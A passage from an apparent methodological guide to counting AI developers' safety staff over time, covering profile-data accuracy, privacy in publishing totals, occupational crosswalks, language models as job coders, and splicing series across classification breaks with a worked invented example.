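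The first version of the article said that OpenAI hadn't responded, but an update the next day added a spokesperson's statement that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial. The statement neither confirmed nor disputed the numbers. Companies seldom discuss the size of individual teams, so this isn't much evidence either way. Kokotajlo was by then a public critic of OpenAI, so his explanation that people were "individually giving up" should be treated with caution, but the named departures support his count. The figures are probably about right as a measure of how many people stayed at the company. As a headcount for August 2024, 16 could be too low or too high.

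### How good are the profiles?

Outsiders depend mainly on professional profiles, which can make even a company's total headcount hard to establish. In July 2024, LinkedIn showed 839 employees at Anthropic. People Data Labs' *Exploring Employee Headcount Accuracy* puts the number at 483 after filtering out incomplete or implausible profiles. This figure may be too low, because People Data Labs sells a competing product and the low-quality profiles it describes account for only about 120 of the difference of 356. The two sources agree better on growth over the previous six months, at 89 and 75 percent. Famous companies attract careless or fake profiles, so a compiler shouldn't add anyone to a roster based on a single sparse profile.

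Matching people to employers can also produce large errors. LinkedIn listed 3,962 employees for Railway, a cloud-computing company that had told investors it had roughly 30. Thousands of those listed were apparently railroad workers in India.

The data firm Revelio Labs has about 104 million usable U.S. profiles, or some 65 percent of workers, according to its *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025). *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) reports that profiles over-represent technical occupations, younger people and larger, more established firms, and that coverage of information technology is particularly good in North America and Europe. Most engineers at a frontier developer therefore probably have a profile. It is harder to tell which of them work on safety, because their profiles may not mention it and embedded engineers may not appear on any safety paper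 either.

LinkedIn coverage can also vary by field. When Zhang and Vucetic looked up 1,989 science and engineering graduates of one American university in 2015, 51 percent of information science majors had a profile, compared with 30 percent of biochemistry majors. Many more people have joined since, but if some of the gap remains, a roster based on profiles will be more complete for machine learning researchers than for the biologists who test models for dangerous knowledge.

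Contractors are the least visible group. Revelio Labs excludes freelancers, self-employed people and interns from its sample, and someone who works through an agency may list the agency as the employer. Researchers will mostly have to identify external personnel from system cards and paper credits.

Profiles also go out of date. Revelio Labs says this happens because people are slow to update them after changing jobs, especially after a layoff, and because data firms collect each profile only from time to time. At Lab A, if 4 of the 12 leavers hadn't updated their profiles, the count would be 46 instead of 42. If 2 of the 6 hires in scope hadn't updated theirs either, it would be 44. These errors partly cancel, but they wouldn't after a mass layoff with no hiring. The simplest remedy is to check again six months later and date each move by the start date on the profile.

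Revelio Labs corrects for late updates with a model trained on past delays, and for missing people with weights. If only a quarter of nurses in a state have profiles, each profile counts as four nurses. These corrections work for large totals, but they can't show whether a particular researcher has left. Weighting is also risky for a small team. If 24 of 30 members have profiles, counting each as 1.25 assumes that the other 6 had the same outcomes, and people who avoid public profiles may differ in other ways. Revelio Labs checks its figures for individual companies against outside benchmarks, such as the annual reports of publicly traded firms, but private companies don't have to file these reports.

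A work-based count is weakest when someone's work changes but their title doesn't. Revelio Labs leaves internal job changes out of its hiring and attrition rates, so those rates can't show that someone moved from alignment research to product work. Reading the individual profile may not help, because a "member of technical staff" can keep that title in both jobs. Telling two kinds of machine learning work apart is surely harder than inferring a broad occupation, and even that is hard. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025) used a language model to assign occupation codes to online résumés. The codes were substantially more accurate than a commercial provider's, but the study still lists them as a potential source of error.

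If the compiler had not noticed that 6 people in Post-training had stopped doing safety work, Lab A's count would have been 48. Recent papers, talks and system-card credits are better evidence of what people work on than job titles, though a lack of new papers proves little about people who rarely published before. Asking people about their tasks is often quicker.

### Publishing totals, not people

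Tracing produces a file of named individuals with a judgment about each one's work, and the compiler should not publish it. Some of the judgments will be wrong, and a public statement that someone no longer does safety work could harm that person's reputation or career. A list of the people who protect a company's models would also help anyone planning to steal those models. Publishing the file carries these risks even if all the information was already public, because few people had put it together.

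Researchers who use profile data often work only with totals. *Global brain drain and gain in high-potential student mobility* (2026) used anonymized LinkedIn figures with a minimum of 300 users per group, and warned that even totals can harm a group if readers misinterpret them. A minimum of 300 would exclude every safety team at Lab A, so about five is more practical. For a real company, the compiler would then have to withhold the table of moves above, because colleagues could easily identify the one person in Global Affairs who changed work. The compiler could still publish the totals: 36 stayed in safety work, 7 changed to other work, 12 left and 6 joined.

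Frequent updates can undo this protection. If the number who stayed drops from 36 to 35 in the month after a well-known researcher changes teams, readers will know how the compiler classified that researcher. Publishing the figures annually makes this less likely.

The private file should hold only what the count needs. Profiles also contain photographs, education and volunteer work. Berry and colleagues used names and photographs to estimate employees' race, ethnicity and gender for research on discrimination, but counting safety staff requires neither photographs nor guesses about ethnicity. The compiler can replace names with code numbers, store the key separately, and correct or remove an entry when the person asks.

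Confidentiality makes the count harder to check, since readers can't see how the compiler classified each person. A second person with access to the file can classify everyone independently, and the compiler can publish how often the two agreed. If they agree on 81 of Lab A's original 90 people, the agreement rate is 90 percent, and the 9 disagreements probably include most of the cases where the definition needs another written example.

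## Building a crosswalk between old and new categories

Tracing people requires their names, but for many past teams an outsider has only a total. A former manager may mention that a policy team had 15 people, or an archived page may list only the size of a department. A crosswalk can convert these totals to new categories because it gives the share of each old category that belongs in each new one. Statistical agencies use crosswalks when they revise their lists of occupations, since they can't ask millions of people for more detail about jobs they held years ago.

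### How categories match

The United States revised its official list of occupations, the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), in 2010 and again in 2018. The Census Bureau uses a shorter version for household surveys. *From a 6-Digit to a 4-Digit Code*, Laughlin's presentation for data users, counts 155 codes added and 125 deleted in the bureau's 2018 version, which has 570 codes.

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) revises its occupational classification every ten years. The 2020 edition has 412 detailed occupations, up from 369, and reclassifies many jobs in information technology, which had been changing quickly. Work on the next edition is due to run from autumn 2026 to spring 2029, according to the ONS's *Standard Occupational Classification 2020 (SOC2020) revision consultation* (2026). AI companies change their categories much more often. OpenAI's safety teams changed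 three times between February and July 2026.

The US crosswalk from the 2010 to the 2018 SOC lists each old occupation beside the new occupation or occupations that replaced it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Explanatory note on the crosswalk* (2017) describes two marks for partial matches. A single hashtag (#) after an old occupation means only part of it went into the new occupation beside it. A double hashtag (##) after a new occupation means only part of it came from the old occupation beside it.

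| Match | Marks | Example from the 2018 revision | Equivalent for teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to one | none | personal care aides got a new code in a different major group | a team gets a new name |
| One to many | # | public relations and fundraising managers became two occupations | a team splits |
| Many to one | ## | librarians and audio-visual collections specialists became one occupation | teams merge |
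| Many to many | # and ## | several occupations each lost some members to project management specialists | a new team takes some members from each of several old ones |

Beckhusen (2020), in *Recent Changes in the Census Industry and Occupation Classification Systems*, explains which matches need an estimate. If an old category moves whole into a new one, users can relabel it. For instance, when the Census Bureau combined shoe and leather workers with shoe machine operators, users could add the two old counts and compare the sum with the new count. If an old category splits, users need to estimate how many of its members went each way. The hashtags that mark splits don't show this, because a split of 99 to 1 gets the same mark as an even split.

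A category can also keep its name while its contents change. The occupation "managers, all other" lost members to several other occupations in 2018 but kept its title. The Census Bureau therefore changed its code from 0430 to 0440, and it never gives a new category a code from an earlier list. The Bureau had earlier warned that "Managers" meant something different in the 2000 census than in 1990. Someone counting safety staff could likewise give a "Safety Systems" team a new code when its remit changes, even if the company keeps the name.

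### Calculating conversion factors

A conversion factor is the share of an old category that belongs in a given new category. To find it, an agency takes a sample of people it has already classified under the old scheme and classifies them again under the new one, which is called dual coding. Let $n_i$ be the number of people in the sample from old category $i$, and $n_{ij}$ the number of those who belong in new category $j$. The factor is

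$$w_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}.$$

The factors for each old category add up to 1 as long as everyone in it has a place in the new scheme. If $X_i$ is the full count for old category $i$, the estimate for new category $j$ is

$$Y_j = \sum_i w_{ij} X_i.$$

The Census Bureau's project management specialists show why the sum is needed. Before 2018 they had no code of their own, so coders put them in one of three leftover categories, depending on details such as whether they managed software projects. Someone who compared the published tables would have seen an occupation of about 650,000 people appear from nowhere. Beckhusen estimates how many there were in 2015:

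| Old category | People in 2015 | Factor | Project management specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, all other | 3,681,343 | 0.140 | 515,020 |
| Business operations specialists, all other | 240,307 | 0.071 | 16,990 |
| Computer occupations, all other | 502,477 | 0.006 | 3,216 |
| Total | | | 535,225 |

(Small discrepancies come from rounding.) The count for 2018 was 647,053, which suggests growth of 21 percent in three years.

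The estimate for 2015 depends almost entirely on one factor, because 96 percent of the total comes from "managers, all other". Beckhusen gives the estimate a margin of error of 4,051 people, but that includes only the sampling error in the old counts, not any error in the factors. If the factor for "managers, all other" were 0.150 instead of 0.140, the estimate would rise by about 37,000, or nine times the margin.

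The bureau calculated the factors from about 2 million survey responses from 2014 to 2017. A computer program coded as many as it could, and clerks coded the rest. Beckhusen writes that the program coded 39 percent of the occupation cases, but a table in the same report lists that as the clerks' share, so it is unclear which coded more. The bureau also discarded any case the program assigned to a code outside the permitted list. This is a reasonable way to remove obvious mistakes, but it could bias the factors if the program made such mistakes more often for some kinds of job.

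Conversion factors are least reliable for small categories. Laughlin gives the example of registered nurses, whom the Census Bureau split into four occupations in 2010. Applying the factors to the 1,933,000 registered nurses of 2009 gives 3,866 nurse midwives, but the actual count a year later was 2,413. The number of nurse midwives almost certainly didn't fall 38 percent in a year. The factor in the presentation is rounded to 0.002, so the unrounded estimate could be anywhere from about 2,900 to 4,800. The 2010 count also has sampling error.

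### The American break of 2003

Broad groups usually remain more comparable after a revision than detailed occupations, because most people who change category move to a similar one. The Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate, was an exception in January 2003. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational and industry classification systems used in the Current Population Survey* (2011), the survey's new codes caused a "complete break in comparability" at all levels of detail, because both the detailed occupations and how they were combined into major groups had changed substantially. A similar revision in 2011 affected comparability less. It introduced 50 detailed occupations, dropped 20 and redefined 18 without changing their titles, but the broad groups kept their names and most of their members.

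Changes in category boundaries can distort safety counts at every level, including the company total. Adding up all of a company's safety teams removes the effect of people moving between them, but not the effect of the company changing what it counts as safety work.

The bureau had coded its survey data for 2000 to 2002 under both the old and new categories, so it could publish those years under the new codes. It then used the average share of each old category that went to each new one in those three years to reconstruct the broad groups back to 1983. For example, 92 percent of the people in the old construction category belonged in the new one, and the other 8 percent were spread over other industries. The bureau warned that converted figures show a general trend but are unlikely to be useful for precise comparisons between two dates or for measuring actual change.

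The factors also contain coding mistakes. The bureau notes that a few members of some detailed occupations appear to end up in odd categories, because a coder made an error or had too little information and the system filled in a guess. These cases are a tiny part of employment, but similar errors would matter much more in a small safety team.

### Why the factors can't be reversed

The 2003 revision greatly shrank the category for farming, forestry and fishing. Many of its former members were reclassified as managers or service workers, probably because the new codes counted farm owners as managers and groundskeepers as service workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Distribution of employment from the 2002 to the 1990 Census Occupational Classification* gives the shares in reverse, from new to old. The new farming group had 1,087,000 people, and 82.7 percent of them, or about 899,000,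 came from the old farming group.

The old group had 3,432,000 people, so those 899,000 were only 26.2 percent of it. Both percentages describe the same people, but the first divides them by the size of the new group and the second by the size of the old one. In symbols, the share of new category $j$ that came from old category $i$ is

$$r_{ji} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_j} = w_{ij}\,\frac{n_i}{n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of people in the sample who belong in new category $j$. The two shares are equal only if the two categories are the same size. Someone who used 26.2 percent in the wrong direction would estimate that 285,000 of the new group came from the old one, less than a third of the true figure.

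The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one table for converting old categories to new ones and another for converting new ones to old. *Crosswalks to Convert US Census Bureau Industry and Occupation Codes, 1980–2018* (2022), a set of tables for health researchers, converts old codes to new ones and warns that it can't be used in reverse.

That set has one crosswalk for each revision, so a researcher who wants to convert 1980 codes to 2018 codes has to apply several in a row. For two revisions, the combined factor from category $i$ to category $k$ is

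$$w_{ik} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,w_{jk}.$$

Combining crosswalks this way assumes that once people are in category $j$, their earlier category doesn't affect where they go next. At a company, that is often false. Suppose a company merges a team of 20 researchers with a team of 20 content moderators and a year later splits them up again exactly as before. Each half of the merged team gets a factor of 0.5, so the combined crosswalk puts 10 of the 20 researchers among the moderators, though none of them are there. If the company reorganizes often, it is better to dual-code people directly from the first scheme to the last.

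### Why the factors age

A factor is an average over everyone in the old category, so it changes when the mix of people changes. Suppose an old category has 100 project managers and 900 other people. Three years later, it has 200 project managers and still has 900 others. An agency that dual-codes the category then will find that 18 percent of its people (200 of 1,100) are project managers. Applying this factor to the earlier total of 1,000 gives 182 project managers, so the converted series rises by only 10 percent while the real number doubled.

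A conversion factor always overstates the new category's earlier counts if it comes from the end of a period in which that category grew faster than the rest of the old one. This matters for safety work because companies usually create a new team for work that has been growing. Factors from the year a team was created will probably overstate how much of its work went on earlier, and so understate that work's growth.

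The Bureau of Labor Statistics faced this problem when it applied shares from 2000–2002 to data from as early as 1983. Its *Historical CPS employment for 1983-99* acknowledges that the shares may have differed in the earlier years and that dual coding may have added errors.

One partial remedy is to calculate separate factors for different kinds of people. The Census Bureau does this by sex and education. When it divided psychologists into three occupations, 23.5 percent of the women with advanced degrees were school psychologists, compared with 14.0 percent of the men. Separate factors account for changes in the proportion of women in the profession, while a single factor doesn't. For a safety team, the compiler could separate researchers from engineers, or use sub-teams if their sizes are known. But dividing a team of 30 soon produces groups too small for reliable factors.

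### Miscoding in the UK

A crosswalk works only if coders apply both classifications correctly. In July 2022, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) announced that several of its surveys had been assigning some people to the wrong occupations since it adopted the 2020 classification. ONS's *The impact of miscoding of occupational data* (2022) traces the problem to the index that coders use to look up job titles. Some titles appear there more than once, with additional information to tell the entries apart, and the new system mishandled this information. For example, a financial accountant in a coal mine belongs in one occupation if qualified and in another if not.

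ONS classed 209 of the 412 detailed occupations as potentially highly affected because more than half of the cases in each could have been miscoded. It still thought that most people had the right code, and that most of those miscoded had been assigned to similar work. The effect on the nine major groups was therefore small, ranging from a fall of 0.2 percent to a rise of 0.3 percent.

To measure the effect on the major groups, ONS looked at people it had interviewed in late 2020, under the old codes, and again in early 2021, under the new ones. It kept only those who had been in the same job for at least a year. Some changed major group because the new classification moved their whole occupation. The others who changed group were probably miscoded, since neither a change of job nor the new classification could explain the move.

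The same check would work for a safety count. After any change of definition, the compiler can list the people whose work stayed the same but whose classification changed. Any reclassification that doesn't follow from the new definition is probably a mistake. Checking person by person is best because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had hoped to publish corrected British figures by spring 2023. According to its *Revision of miscoded occupational data in the ONS Labour Force Survey, UK* (2023), it moved the date twice to allow more checking and settled on July 11, 2023, two and a half years after the first faulty interviews. ONS could correct the data only because it still had people's original answers. A compiler of safety counts should therefore keep the job descriptions and other evidence behind each classification, along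 with the classification itself.

### Language models as coders

Dual coding requires someone to read every job description twice, and language models can now do much of that reading. *Transforming Zambia’s Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence* (Rossow, Edison and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 1,000 survey responses that senior officials had coded as a reference. The best model chose the right detailed occupation 62.5 percent of the time, compared with about 51 percent for the interviewers who normally code them. The cheapest model cost about a dollar per thousand responses. Most of the remaining errors came from incomplete job descriptions or mistakes in the reference codes, so a better model might not have done much better.

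Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, coded 36,062 job descriptions with a model small enough to run on consumer hardware, which kept the data private. They gave the model each description along with the relevant passages of the official coding guide. It matched the experts' detailed occupation code 42.6 percent of the time and their broadest occupation group 70.7 percent of the time. Other automatic tools got at most 26 percent of the detailed codes right on the same data. A perfect score isn't a realistic target because, according to the study, human coders agree with each other 51 to 56 percent of the time.

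For a crosswalk, the pattern of coding errors matters more than their number. Many random mistakes cancel when the compiler calculates a factor. But Langezaal and colleagues' model classified only 2.3 percent of bookkeepers correctly and put more than half among bookkeeping clerks, who do similar tasks at a lower skill level. A factor based on those codes would be badly wrong however large the sample. Coders could make similarly systematic errors when separating alignment research from ordinary model training.

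Models do better on coarser questions. When Langezaal and colleagues used the model's codes only to infer whether people had been exposed to hazards such as dust or pesticides, the results matched those from the experts' codes in about 90 to 99 percent of cases. Agreement was high partly because many people weren't exposed to anything. Among people who were exposed, the model's codes gave the right result for as few as 73 percent, for aromatic solvents. Safety counts have the same problem. If 3.4 percent of a company's staff work on safety, a model that labels everyone as non-safety staff is right 96.6 percent of the time but identifies none of the safety staff. The compiler should therefore check what share of known safety staff the model identifies.

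The wording of the categories also affects the results. Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter (2026), in *Between the Embedding and the Prompt*, ran 119 experiments on German survey data and found that changing the occupation descriptions given to the model shifted its accuracy by 11 to 21 percentage points. How people described their own work mattered more than any design choice, including the choice of model. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* gave its model only a job title and employer name, and needed a second step to replace codes that didn't exist in the official list. A title and employer are too little information to classify someone with a vague title like "member of technical staff".

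Some surveys use a language model to follow up on vague answers. *SOCbot* (2026) uses one to code each person's job during the interview and to generate questions about tasks, industry or qualifications when the job title isn't enough. It was about as reliable as trained human coders. The Office for National Statistics' *Survey Assist* does something similar in a UK labor survey. A compiler who interviews safety staff could use a model to generate follow-up questions based on the written definition, provided staff are willing to answer.

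A compiler who uses a model should run the same model with the same instructions on both the old and the new categories. Switching to a better model halfway through could itself break the series, because the new model might classify borderline cases differently.

### Lab A's crosswalk

At Lab A, the invented developer, the compiler has already traced everyone in the three teams of 2023, so the 78 people who stayed at the company can serve as the dual-coded sample. Each has an old team and a new one, which gives these factors:

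| Team in 2023 | Stayed | To Safety Systems | To Post-training | To Global Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 22 | 4/22 = 0.18 | 18/22 = 0.82 | 0 |
| Policy Research | 11 | 5/11 = 0.45 | 0 | 6/11 = 0.55 |
| Usage Enforcement | 45 | 45/45 = 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In the American notation, Alignment and Policy Research would each get one hash sign because they split, and Safety Systems would get two because it draws on all three teams.

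Applying the first column of factors to the full teams of 2023, which had 30, 15 and 45 people, gives

$$30 \times \tfrac{4}{22} + 15 \times \tfrac{5}{11} + 45 \times 1 = 5.5 + 6.8 + 45 = 57.3.$$

Under Lab A's 2024 structure, Safety Systems would have had about 57 people in 2023. It had 65 at the end of 2024, an increase of about 13 percent. The team-name count, which compared Safety Systems with Alignment alone, showed an increase of 117 percent.

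The calculation assumes that the 12 people who left would have been placed in the same proportions as their teammates who stayed. Nobody can check this. The 2023 figure would be 54 if none of the 12 would have gone to Safety Systems, and 66 if all of them would have, which would mean that Safety Systems shrank slightly. The assumption could well be wrong, since some people may have left because of where the company planned to put them. If the 8 who left Alignment were mostly researchers who didn't want to work on Post-training, 57.3 is a little too high.

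The factors can't be used in reverse here either. Although 18 percent of the Alignment members who stayed went to Safety Systems, they make up only 6 percent of its staff. Applying the 18 percent to the 65 people in Safety Systems would give about 12 from Alignment, three times the real number.

The figure of 57.3 includes the 30 people in Usage Enforcement who handle spam and other minor abuse, so it also isn't a count of people doing safety work. The crosswalk only makes the 2023 total comparable with the size of Safety Systems in 2024.

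### When to use a crosswalk and when to trace

Tracing is better when teams are small and the compiler can find most of the people. It shows what each person does now, while a factor applies one ratio to the whole old team. Lab A's crosswalk puts 82 percent of Alignment in Post-training, but only tracing revealed that a third of those people had stopped doing safety work. With only 90 people to look up, a compiler would have no reason to estimate the outcome from team totals.

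A crosswalk is better when only the totals are known, as is often true for earlier years and for large departments whose members have little public presence.

The two methods work well together, because tracing a sample can supply the factors for a team that is too big to trace in full. Suppose a trust and safety department of 600 people breaks up. The compiler traces 60 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 24 now work in a new misuse team. The factor is 0.40, so an estimated 240 people moved there. Chance alone could put this estimate off by about 70 in either direction, but it may still be good enough to tell a large transfer from a small one.

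The sample has to be random, or at least typical of the department. If the compiler traces the 60 people who are easiest to find, the sample will probably include too many researchers and too few reviewers and contractors, and the factor will mostly reflect where the researchers went. The compiler can draw names fairly from a staff directory or an old organization chart, and should record anyone who can't be found instead of replacing them with someone easier to trace.

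Factors from one company shouldn't be used for another, even if the team names match. The share of Lab A's Policy Research team that went to Safety Systems depended on who was on the team and what its managers decided that year. A policy research team at another developer might have moved entirely or not at all.

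## Joining the pieces into one series

At Lab A, the invented developer, the crosswalk raised the 2023 figure from 30 to 57.3, making it comparable with the 2024 count of 65 people in Safety Systems. The counts of 12 for 2021 and 20 for 2022 are still based on team names. Before joining them to the later figures, the compiler has to decide where the series breaks and how large the break is.

### Why statistical tests are little help

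Economists often look for breaks with the Chow test. It compares how well one straight line fits a whole series with how well two separate lines fit the years before and after a given date. Let $S$ be the sum of squared errors around the single line, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ the sums around the two separate lines. With $n$ points and $k$ parameters per line (two, for a level and a slope), the test statistic is

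$$F = \frac{(S - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n - 2k)}.$$

A large $F$ suggests a break, but the threshold depends on the number of points. At the usual 5 percent significance level, it is about 3.6 with 20 yearly points, 5.1 with 10, and 19 with 6. With four points, as at Lab A, the test can't be run, because two lines can fit four points exactly, leaving no errors to compare.

A variant of the test for a single new point fits a line to the earlier points and measures how far the new one is from that line. For Lab A it gives a score of 17.7 against a threshold of 12.7, so the jump to 65 is just significant, but only because 12, 20 and 30 happen to lie almost on a straight line. If the 2022 count had been 23, the score would have been 8.5, and the jump would not have been significant.

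The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for finding breaks at unknown dates. It tries every permitted date, or combination of dates, and keeps those that reduce the errors most. Each segment needs a minimum number of points. With a minimum of three, a ten-year series has only five possible places for a single break. The break can't begin in either of the last two years, when a compiler is most likely to suspect one. The method's thresholds are also unreliable for short series because they come from theory about long ones.

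Even with a hundred points, a statistical test could show only that the count jumped, not whether the company hired 35 researchers or renamed a team of 35. Break dates should therefore come from the event log and the compiler's notes on changes of source or definition.

### Estimating a shift at a known date

Once the date is known, a model can estimate the size of the break. A simple one, which van den Brakel and Roels (2010), in *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities*, applied to a Dutch survey, is

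$$y_t = L_t + \beta\,\delta_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $y_t$ is the published figure for year $t$, $L_t$ is a trend that bends slowly, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random error. The variable $\delta_t$ is 0 before the change of method and 1 afterward, so $\beta$ is the size of the shift.

Statistics Netherlands had 11 yearly figures on how people behaved toward the environment and their neighbors. The first eight came from home interviews and the last three from telephone interviews. One question asked how often people separated chemical waste from other garbage. With data up to 2006, the basic model estimated that the new method had raised the share answering "always" by 4.3 percentage points. With one more year of data, the estimate fell to 1.9 points, with a standard error about as large. In the version the office adopted, the estimate fell only from 4.3 to 3.1.

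Van den Brakel and Roels considered the usual diagnostic tests not very useful with only 11 data points, so they checked the model on simulated data. Its estimates of the shift were right on average. Quadrupling the length of the series reduced the standard error by less than a fifth for two of the three simulated shifts, but halved it for the third. Most of the information about a shift comes from the years just before and after the change, so a longer history often adds little.

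The model's main weakness is that it treats any real change in the year the method changes as part of the shift. This risk is tolerable for a survey of household habits, which change slowly, but it is much bigger for safety teams, because companies tend to hire, move and lose people in the same reorganization that changes the team names.

For example, a straight line through Lab A's first three counts reaches 38.7 in 2024. The actual count was 65, so the model would estimate the shift at 26.3. The crosswalk estimate is 27.3, the difference between 57.3 and 30. The two estimates are close only by chance. If Lab A had hired another 20 people into Safety Systems during 2024, the model's estimate would have risen to 46.3, while the crosswalk's would have stayed at 27.3.

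### Measuring one date both ways

The safer method is an overlap, meaning a date for which the compiler has both the old measure and the new one. If $x_s$ is the old measure on date $s$ and $y_s$ the new one, the shift is simply

$$\hat\beta = y_s - x_s.$$

Both figures describe the same people on the same day, so hiring and departures can't affect the difference, and no assumption about the trend is needed.

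Statistical offices have learned the value of overlapping old and new surveys from redesigns that had no overlap. In 2005, Statistics Netherlands changed its crime survey and could not afford to run the old version alongside the new one. The estimated number of offences rose sharply, just when the government was trying to reduce crime (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2017, *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns*). The office ran both versions side by side at later redesigns. In 2008, about 6,500 people answered the new version and 19,000 answered the old one. In the United States, the 1997 redesign of the National Health Interview Survey also had no overlap, and it made childhood asthma appear to have become less common.

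According to Van den Brakel and colleagues, dual coding is enough if the original records work under both methods, as they usually do when only a classification changes. If the records themselves would come out differently, as with a new questionnaire, the office has to collect data both ways for a while in a parallel run. Smith et al. (2024), in *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection*, call this the recommended approach but note that having interviewers work with different questionnaires is difficult.

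The same distinction applies to safety counts. A compiler who changes the definition of safety work can classify the people already on file under both the old and new definitions. Switching from LinkedIn profiles to a company document requires counts from both sources for the same date, because they don't list the same people. For a few hundred people, one extra count on the old basis takes little work, and it is best done while the old source is still available.

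Lab A's overlap is imperfect because Safety Systems didn't exist in 2023, so the figure of 57.3 for that year is an estimate from later moves. That estimate is still better than the trend model's because it is based on what happened to 78 people.

### Five ways to treat the earlier years

An overlap gives the size of the break on one date. The compiler still has to decide what to do with the years before it:

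| Method | Estimate for earlier year $t$ | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a gap and flag it | none | nothing |
| Splice by ratio | $x_t \times y_s/x_s$ | the old measure was always the same fraction of the new one |
| Splice by difference | $x_t + (y_s - x_s)$ | the gap between the measures was always the same number of people |
| Interpolate between benchmarks | $x_t \times r_t$ | the ratio between the measures changed steadily |
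| Back-cast from individual records | number of people in year $t$ who meet the new definition | the records for year $t$ are nearly complete |

A benchmark is a year that the compiler has measured both ways. With benchmarks in years $a$ and $b$, the ratio for a year between them is

$$r_t = \frac{y_a}{x_a} + \frac{t-a}{b-a}\left(\frac{y_b}{x_b} - \frac{y_a}{x_a}\right).$$

Splicing by ratio keeps the old series' percentage growth, but zeros stay zero, so a company that had no safety-named team in 2020 would appear to have had no safety staff that year, even if it had some. Splicing by difference keeps the yearly changes in headcount, but it can produce negative headcounts if the new measure is much lower than the old one.

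The old figures are still useful when the series has a gap. Researchers who used the American health survey to study obesity among workers analyzed the years up to 1995 separately from the years from 1997 on, so they could compare years within each period without guessing at the effect of the redesign.

Eurostat is now handling a change of this kind as Europe adopts a revised classification of business activities. Its *Backcasting* page distinguishes methods for reclassifying individual businesses in the official register from methods for converting the published series. Converting the series depends on reclassifying businesses first, because it requires a register coded under both classifications for at least one year. In its regulation on the change, the European Commission asks that users get both codes for at least the reference year 2025.

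Converting totals is much quicker than recoding individual members because the same set of factors can be used for every earlier year, but the factors become less accurate as the mix of members changes. Recoding each member for each year avoids that problem if the records still exist. For a safety team, this means applying the written definition to everyone who worked there in 2021, then doing the same for 2022.

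### Lab A's earlier years

With the overlap at the end of 2023, the compiler can convert Lab A's earlier counts to the 2024 team structure in two ways. Splicing by ratio multiplies each count by 57.3/30, or 1.91. Splicing by difference adds 27.3 to each:

| End of year (invented figures) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Growth, 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-name count | 12 | 20 | 30 | 65 | 5.4-fold |
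| Spliced by ratio | 22.9 | 38.2 | 57.3 | 65 | 2.8-fold |
| Spliced by difference | 39.3 | 47.3 | 57.3 | 65 | 1.7-fold |

The two spliced series are identical from 2023 on, but they disagree widely about 2021. Nothing in the counts themselves shows which is better.

Suppose the event log records that Lab A set up Usage Enforcement only in 2023. Then neither splice works. The ratio splice adds about 11 people to 2021 and the difference splice adds 27, but Usage Enforcement accounts for 45 of the 57.3 people in the overlap, so most of either adjustment represents a team that didn't exist in 2021.

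A rough correction is possible. If Policy Research already had 15 people in 2021, and the crosswalk's factors apply to both remaining teams, the figure on the 2024 basis would be

$$12 \times \tfrac{4}{22} + 15 \times \tfrac{5}{11} = 2.2 + 6.8 = 9.0.$$

The same calculation gives 10.5 for 2022. The ratio splice is then about two and a half times too high for 2021, and the difference splice more than four times. Growth from 2021 to 2024 would be about sevenfold, more than even the growth in the team-name count, because the enforcement staff arrived during that period.

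Interpolation wouldn't fix the figure for 2022. With benchmarks of 9.0 for 2021 and 57.3 for 2023, the ratio between the new and old measures rises from 0.75 to 1.91, with a midpoint of 1.33. Multiplying the count of 20 by that midpoint gives 26.6 people instead of 10.5. Interpolation spreads the arrival of Usage Enforcement over two years, although it happened in one.

The corrected figures are uncertain because they apply 2024 factors to people who may have left long before the reorganization. The compiler should look up the 12 people in Alignment in 2021 and the 20 in 2022, find out who worked in Policy Research then, and recalculate both years from those records. If that isn't possible, the compiler should start the converted series in 2023, show the team-name counts for 2021 and 2022 separately, and flag the break.

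### China's researchers in 2009

R&D statistics include two large examples of real breaks. In the first, the count of researchers in China fell by 28 percent in one year.

*Basic Statistics on Scientific and Technological Activities*, from the National Bureau of Statistics of China, gives 1.965 million full-time-equivalent R&D personnel for 2008, of whom 1.592 million were "scientists and engineers." The bureau's *Full-time Equivalent of R&D Personnel (2009)* gives 2.291 million for 2009, of whom 1.152 million were "researchers." The total rose by 17 percent, but the share fell from 81 percent classed as scientists and engineers to 50 percent classed as researchers.

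The changed heading points to a change of definition. China adopted the Frascati Manual's definition of a researcher in 2009, according to CEIC's *China Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*, a data vendor's copy of OECD figures and notes. Until then, only independent research institutions had used that definition, while companies, universities and others had counted "scientists and engineers", a category defined by UNESCO. China also extended its surveys of businesses and government bodies in 2009, which would have tended to raise the count. The series therefore has two breaks in that year, probably in opposite directions.

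This makes the effect of the new definition hard to isolate. Under the old definition, the count grew by 12 percent in 2008. If it had grown at the same rate in 2009, it would have reached 1.78 million, so the two changes together perhaps lowered the count by 35 percent rather than 28. The new definition alone probably lowered it by more, because the wider surveys offset some of the drop. The bureau's two tables contain no year counted under both definitions, so users have no overlap with which to splice them.

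International agencies kept the old figures and flagged them. A chart in the National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018), based on OECD data, still shows China's counts from before 2009, with a note that they don't meet OECD standards. The chart plots them in the same series as the later counts, so a reader who skips the note would think China had suddenly lost more than 400,000 researchers.

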